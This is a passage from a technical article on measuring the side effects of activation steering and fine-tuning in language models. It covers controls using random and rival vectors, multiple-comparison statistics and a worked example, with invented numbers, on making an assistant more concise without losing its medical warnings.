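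Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, which seems to conflict with the 10-point loss in mathematics that Raj found. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Siu and colleagues' main reasoning tests are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, where one mistake can make the answer wrong. Raj's vectors also stayed within their budget on multiple-choice questions.

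Effectiveness and entanglement are more useful reported separately than as a ratio. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a single figure for comparing methods, but vectors that do very little can score high. On bias, one method scored above 7 on two models despite only a small improvement.

### Steering only when a prompt calls for it

Siu and colleagues also tested whether conditional steering reduces side effects. This method compares the prompt's activations with a stored direction that represents relevant prompts and applies the steering vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which gives steering something like an edit scope.

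They compared it with two unconditional settings. The standard one excludes any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other drops this filter and uses whichever combination works best on the target, which often more than doubled entanglement.

Conditional steering clearly improves on the unfiltered setting. When suppressing refusals, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of the standard setting. For hallucinations, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only a little entanglement. Compared with the standard setting, it mostly improves effectiveness, because the standard setting's filter already limited side effects.

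Conditional steering worked poorly for bias because questions that test for bias look too much like ordinary instructions, so the system steered when it shouldn't have. Even when the system steers only on the right prompts, the vector still has side effects on them. For example, conditional steering against one type of hallucination left Llama-3.1-8B partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments.

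### Comparing vectors of equal strength

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what the model writes. Before crediting an effect to a particular vector, a tester needs to compare it with the effects of other vectors of the same length.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this comparison for two simple tasks, translating English words into Spanish with Llama and putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen. They gave each model ten examples with the answers mixed up, such as "gato" for "dog" and "perro" for "cat", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Then, at one layer, they added a vector made from the model's activations on correct examples. They scored how much the vector helped the right answer, where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as replacing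 the last token's activations, from that layer onward, with those from the correct prompt.

They compared the task's vector with four others of equal length. Two came from the difference between the model's activations on correct and mixed-up prompts, one for the prompt in question and one averaged over other prompts. The third was the vector for another task, and the fourth was random.

| | Llama, translation | Qwen, past tense |
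|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| The three structured comparison vectors | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked. In Qwen, all three structured alternatives outperformed it. Two of them also carry information about forming the past tense, so their success isn't very surprising, but the third was made for a different task. Testing only a random vector would have made Qwen's steering look specific too.

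The vectors were also 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference between the model's activations on mixed-up and correct prompts. When scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect, scoring 0.017 and 0.007. Their original length may explain why so many directions work in Qwen, since adding such a long vector could have effects largely unrelated to its intended meaning.

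The study used one task and one layer per model, so the contrast may come from the tasks rather than the models. However, results for this type of vector do vary greatly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods, including this one, on up to 36 models and found that many models showed no improvement.

Raj used more demanding random controls. One was built from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but with the labels in each pair swapped at random. Another was a random vector scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The real vectors changed the probability of the answer matching the intended behavior by 0.124 on average, while the change from every control was near zero. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but not what happened in Qwen, because none of these controls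 was a working vector for something else.

Random vectors aren't always harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in a model's stories, a random vector lowered the main measure by 6.6 points at one high strength and by 7.8 points at a higher one. The purpose-built vectors had far larger effects, but a tester who compared them only with the unsteered model would have misjudged those effects by those amounts.

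*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, with a vector for a rival goal as the control. To test a vector for one ethical framework, such as one of those CounterMoral covers, the researcher builds a second vector from the same data and changes only the framework named in the instruction. Both vectors should then share any effect of instructing the model to follow an ethical framework, which a random vector lacks. If answers under the two vectors score similarly on the first framework, the first vector has no effect specific to that framework. The paper reports that the vectors were interchangeable, though both could have passed a test against random vectors.

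### Steering in an editing toolkit

Software for knowledge editing now supports steering too. In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) redesigned the EasyEdit package around steering vectors, with a library of ready-made vectors and tools for combining them. Users can steer a model's safety, sentiment, personality, reasoning style, factual answers or language. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn that increasing the steering strength doesn't consistently improve the result.

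Most of the tests built for edits were not carried over to steering. In the paper's general-purpose evaluation, a language model scores whether an answer expresses the target concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The first score corresponds roughly to reliability. The other two check for general damage, but neither tests locality, since a steered model could become more sycophantic while its answers stayed relevant and fluent. The paper's own experiments report the share of safe or positive answers, and fluency.

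Measuring fluency did reveal one poor tradeoff. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a method called LM-Steer raised the share of positive answers only from 55.5% to 59.4%, while fluency fell from 5.03 to 3.32. Users can define evaluations for other behaviors, but they would have to choose which behaviors to check.

The same three scores come from an earlier benchmark, AxBench. By those scores, some recent steering methods beat a plain prompt. But when Yang and colleagues included the other side effects, such as lost knowledge, bias and changes in refusal, no activation steering method on either model they tested had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage overall.

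## Designing a side-effect test for a behavior change

A developer can build most of a side-effect test for a steered or fine-tuned model from parts that editing researchers already use. As an illustration, with invented numbers throughout, suppose a company runs a general assistant that answers questions about everything from recipes to medicines. Its answers average 180 words, and the company wants them a third shorter. A developer tries a steering vector for concision and, separately, fine-tuning on short answers, and needs to know what else each method changes.

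Each step adapts something from knowledge editing and loses something on the way:

| Step | What it adapts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| List what may change | Edit scope | Consequences that logic can derive |
| Write paraphrases, near neighbors and distant prompts | Paraphrase and neighborhood prompts, ripple curves | A database that supplies the neighbors |
| Put a cue in some prompts | CounterFact+ | A cue that ought to have no effect |
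| Set both methods to the same effect | Reliability | A point at which the change is complete |
| Compare the unmodified model with itself | Before-and-after measures | A perfect score for a model that hasn't changed |
| Sort expected changes from unwanted ones | Separate scores for entailed changes and spillover | A correct answer to check against |
| Work out what the counts can show | Averages over thousands of records | Ready-made questions in large numbers |

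### Writing down what may change

The developer starts with three lists:

| Should change | May change either way | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in ordinary answers | Length of explanations, number of examples, offers of further help, warmth | Safety warnings, accuracy, refusals of harmful requests, admissions of uncertainty, length when the user asks for detail |

Testers have to write the lists before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to call every change expected. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule to grading medical answers. Before reading any answers, graders separate essential safety content from optional caveats and list the acceptable alternatives. If a user on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen, the warning about bleeding is essential. Suggesting another painkiller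 and sending the user to a pharmacist are both acceptable.

The middle list is the hardest to write. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to be concise and had a judge compare their answers with answers written without that instruction. The concise answers seemed more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. When they asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48%. At least for that model and judge, seeming less expert was largely part of being concise, so it belongs in the middle list. Cho and colleagues concede that what counts as "unintended" is subjective.

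The analogy with editing facts is weakest at this step. If an edit places the Louvre in Rome, and Rome is in Italy, it follows that the Louvre is in Italy. The instruction "be more concise" doesn't determine what a shorter answer should leave out, so the developer has to specify it, for instance by allowing cuts to examples but not to warnings. Two teams with different lists of permitted cuts could reach opposite verdicts on the same answers, so a published result means little without its list.

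### Writing the prompts

The paraphrases are ordinary requests, reworded in ways the developer did not use to build the vector or train the model. They test whether answers get shorter in general or only on familiar prompts.

The near neighbors are requests where brevity could do harm. One hundred ask about medicines that need a specific warning, and others ask for a detailed explanation. Another 300 describe emergencies, such as chest pain, where the answer must tell the user to get help at once. The distant prompts cover arithmetic, code, upset customers and borderline-harmful requests, so that each behavior on the list can appear. Using prompts at several distances lets the developer plot something like a ripple curve.

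CounterFact's builders could look up neighbors in Wikidata, but no such database exists for behaviors, so the developer has to choose them by hand.

Some of the medicine questions also get a cue, an earlier message in which the user thanks the assistant and says that short answers are perfect. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, uses a similar contrast in its misinformation questions, where only some system prompts ask for brief answers. In CounterFact+, the cue is the edited statement, which should have no effect on the answer, whereas a request for short answers should shorten them in any model. The developer therefore gives the cue to the unmodified model too, and compares only whether the two models' answers still include the warnings.

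Any change to a prompt can alter the answer, so a third version of each prompt opens with an irrelevant sentence instead of the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were still significant, where chance alone would produce about six at the 5% level.

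### Setting both methods to the same effect

A method can look safe because it barely changes the target behavior. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA lowered relevance by 0.30 points, slightly more than the 0.27 for their average-difference vector. But LoRA also raised the target concept by 1.08 points, more than three times as much as the vector did.

Giving both methods the same data doesn't solve this. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared a steering method with LoRA on equal numbers of training examples, and the two had very different effects on the target. The comparison is still informative because steering had the larger effect and did less damage. When the method with the larger effect does more damage, only matching the two methods' effects on the target can show which is better.

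The developer therefore chooses a target of 120 words and adjusts each method to reach it. Suppose steering strengths of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 give average lengths of 155, 120 and 90 words, while fine-tuning gives 130 words after 200 training steps and 110 after 300. The developer would steer at a strength of 0.04, try fine-tuning for 250 steps, and check the lengths on new prompts.

Researchers usually tune steering vectors for maximum effect. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, then steps of 0.1 around the best one, and keeps the strength that expresses the trait most while coherence stays at 75 or above. This is sensible for a single vector, but two methods tuned this way will generally have different effects.

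Side effects don't grow in proportion to the intended effect, and Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering improved other measures. They plot side effects against the intended effect over a range of steering strengths, which also shows whether the curves cross. If the budget allows, the developer should repeat the comparison at a second length, such as 150 words.

Matching the methods on word count is crude, but it is better here than matching them on a judge's rating of concision. The rubric in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) classifies a short answer with little content as empty rather than concise. Such a rating already includes some of the damage the developer wants to measure, so matching on it would hide part of the difference between the methods.

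Making a model more concise has no natural endpoint, unlike editing a fact, which is complete once the model consistently outputs the new answer, such as "Rome". Any conclusion about side effects therefore applies only to the response lengths tested.

A useful third version is the unmodified model with an instruction to answer in about 120 words. If it loses as many warnings as the steered model, the loss probably comes from brevity rather than steering.

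### Measuring the unmodified model against itself

An unedited model scores 100% on a before-and-after measure because its most likely answer never changes, but free-form answers vary from one sample to the next. If a model gives the warfarin warning 90% of the time, two of its answers to the same question will differ in whether they include the warning $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$ of the time. A tester who compared one answer from before the change with one from after it could therefore report that 18% of answers had changed, even if the change had no effect.

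The developer therefore runs the unmodified model twice with different random seeds and scores the second run as if it were a modified model. The usual remedy for the noise is to average. Miller (2024) argues that evaluations are experiments and need the statistics of experiments, and Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging them when the model reasons in writing. With $N$ prompts, $K$ answers to each from both versions, and a warning rate of $p$, the standard error of the difference is

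$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{NK}}$$

For 100 prompts and $p=0.9$, one answer per prompt gives a standard error of 4.2 points, so only a difference of more than about 8 points would be statistically significant. Ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error to 2.6 points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models that each answer a 164-question coding test once need to differ by about 12 points for statistical significance. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

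Wang also splits the noise into two parts. If $A$ and $B$ are two models' scores on prompt $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A-B]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\bigl[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A-B]\bigr]}_{\text{choice of prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A-B]\bigr]}_{\text{choice of answers}}$$

When $A$ and $B$ are the same model, the expected difference is zero on every prompt, so the first term is zero. Comparing the unmodified model with itself therefore measures only the second term. A real side effect will be larger on some prompts than on others, so a claim about medicine questions in general needs a wider margin than the one from the self-comparison. This wider margin can be calculated from the spread of the measured differences across prompts.

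The self-comparison also leaves out random variation from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and the scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test would suggest. The developer should therefore fine-tune several times with different seeds, and rebuild the steering vector from different examples. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) has a usable rule for its main comparisons, which counts a difference only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that vary only in their seed.

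For steering, another baseline is a random vector of equal strength. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the side effects of one vector at five strengths, alongside those of matched random vectors. At every strength, the random vectors caused 54% to 60% as much Kullback–Leibler divergence as the real one, so more than half of the real vector's divergence could come from the disturbance that adding any vector causes.

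### Separating expected changes from unwanted ones

The developer then scores the answers before and after the change. For required content, the developer can count the prompts where the unmodified model gave the warning and the modified one didn't, as Huang and colleagues do with facts that an edit damages. If the model gives the warning 90% of the time, $0.9\times0.1=9\%$ of single-answer comparisons would count as losses even without a change, so the developer must first subtract the loss rate from comparing the unmodified model with itself.

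A language model judges the answers because no reference answer exists. Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't blind the judge, because it can still see which answer is shorter. A narrow question about a single answer, such as "Does this answer warn about bleeding?", leaves less room for a preference for long answers than a comparison such as "Which answer is more responsible?" A person should check a sample of the verdicts, particularly for short answers that give a warning in only a few words.

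The judge then assigns each remaining change to one of the three lists. Shorter explanations and missing warnings are both losses of content, so the judge needs the lists to classify them differently. The clinical rubric flags critical safety errors separately instead of relying on the numerical score, and it makes sense to do the same here. Otherwise, gains in readability could offset missing warnings in the average.

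The developer also has to decide in advance how much loss is tolerable. In the example, the limit for warnings is 3 points. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) counts a change as a behavioral shift only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the measure and the application. The statistics paper *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) mentions a suitable rule for accepting a new model, that it must be better on some measures and not meaningfully worse on others. To meet the second condition, the worst loss compatible with the data has to be within the limit. Failing to find a significant loss isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will often miss a real one.

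### False alarms and sample size

For everything else, the developer borrows the list of 67 assistant behaviors from Ong and colleagues, which leaves 66 besides concision. Testing each at the 5% level gives

$$66\times0.05=3.3$$

false alarms on average if nothing has changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.95^{66}\approx97\%$. They aren't, because many of these behaviors rise and fall together with how much the model elaborates. The average of 3.3 holds anyway, but the false alarms tend to come in clusters, with none in one experiment and ten in the next.

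Two kinds of correction are common. The strict kind limits the chance of even one false alarm. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, requires each p-value to be below $0.05/66\approx0.00076$, and Holm's method is a slightly more powerful version. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

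$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{66}\times0.05$$

and reports that change and all those before it. The tenth-smallest p-value, for example, needs to be below 0.0076. This suits a screening test, where missing a real change usually costs more than checking a false one. Ong and colleagues used it on their cross-effect matrices. Without a correction, about 172 of the 3,432 pairs they tested in Gemma-3-4B would look significant by chance even if steering had no side effects at all.

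The correction has to cover every test the developer ran, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software package for such comparisons, applied Holm's method to published scores for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons, and after correcting for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant. The warnings are an exception because the developer singled them out in advance, so they get their own test, without correction for the 66 others.

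Correcting for many tests makes each one less sensitive, so each needs more data to compensate. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) calculate how many judgments are needed from a judge that guesses which of two models wrote an answer. If the judge's scores rank a random pair of answers correctly 62% of the time, where chance is 50%, detecting this with 80% power takes 144 judgments in a single test, but 412 under a Bonferroni-style threshold for 135 tests.

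Rare failures need the most data. Suppose that the steered model tells the user to get help in all 300 emergencies. If its true failure rate were $r$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx1\%$$

With an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, there could still be 100 failures in 10,000 emergency questions a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. The prompts must also be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts make 300 answers, but repeating those prompts won't reveal a failure on a kind of emergency they don't cover.

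### Searching for changes that are not on the list

Pope and colleagues search for side effects without a list of behaviors to check. A language model reads answers from both versions of the model to the same prompts and proposes a difference. A second model then uses that description to guess which version wrote each answer to prompts the first model hasn't seen. The difference counts only if these guesses are better than chance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

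They tried it on Llama3-8B after ten ROME edits with zsRE facts. Standard yes-or-no questions about the model's personality and values showed almost no change. The search found that the edited model digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places, and that it more often justified harm or deception. On a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the same search found no differences on 135 sets of personality prompts, which is some evidence that it doesn't report differences that aren't there.

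Such searches need the statistical check. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models that look for behavior patterns report false ones. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. A correction that works even when the patterns overlap reduced this to about the intended 10%, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries.

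When the intended change is concision, a judge can tell a 120-word answer from a 180-word one by length alone, without using the proposed description. Comparing the steered model with the fine-tuned one mostly avoids this problem, because both write answers of about the same length. Comparing either one with the unmodified model told to be brief also mostly avoids it.

### Reading the results

Suppose the medicine questions, with ten answers each, and the emergency questions, with one each, give these invented results:

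| | Unmodified | Unmodified, second run | Told to be brief | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 180 | 181 | 121 | 120 | 119 |
| Required warning given (%) | 90.0 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Required warning given, with the cue (%) | 87.0 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 77.9 | 76.4 |
| Emergencies without advice to get help, of 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two unmodified runs differ by 0.6 points, well within the 2.6 points expected from chance. The steered model lost 7.9 points and fails the test. Telling the model to be brief lowered the score by 2.9 points, so about 5 points of the loss seem to come from steering itself.

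The fine-tuned model lost 0.8 points without the cue, which could easily be chance. But it doesn't pass yet, because the data are also compatible with a loss of $0.8+2.6=3.4$ points, and the limit is 3. With 20 answers per prompt, the margin of error would narrow to 1.9 points, and the same loss would pass if we account only for chance variation in the answers.

The cue changes the conclusion because it lowered the unmodified model's warning rate by 3.0 points and the fine-tuned model's by 12.8, so 9.8 points of the latter drop come from the fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned to leave out warnings mainly when a user has asked for short answers, which the plain prompts could not reveal. Neither version is ready to release. The developer could add training examples where the user asks for a short answer and the reply keeps the warning, then test again on new medicine questions, since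 the old ones have influenced the training data.
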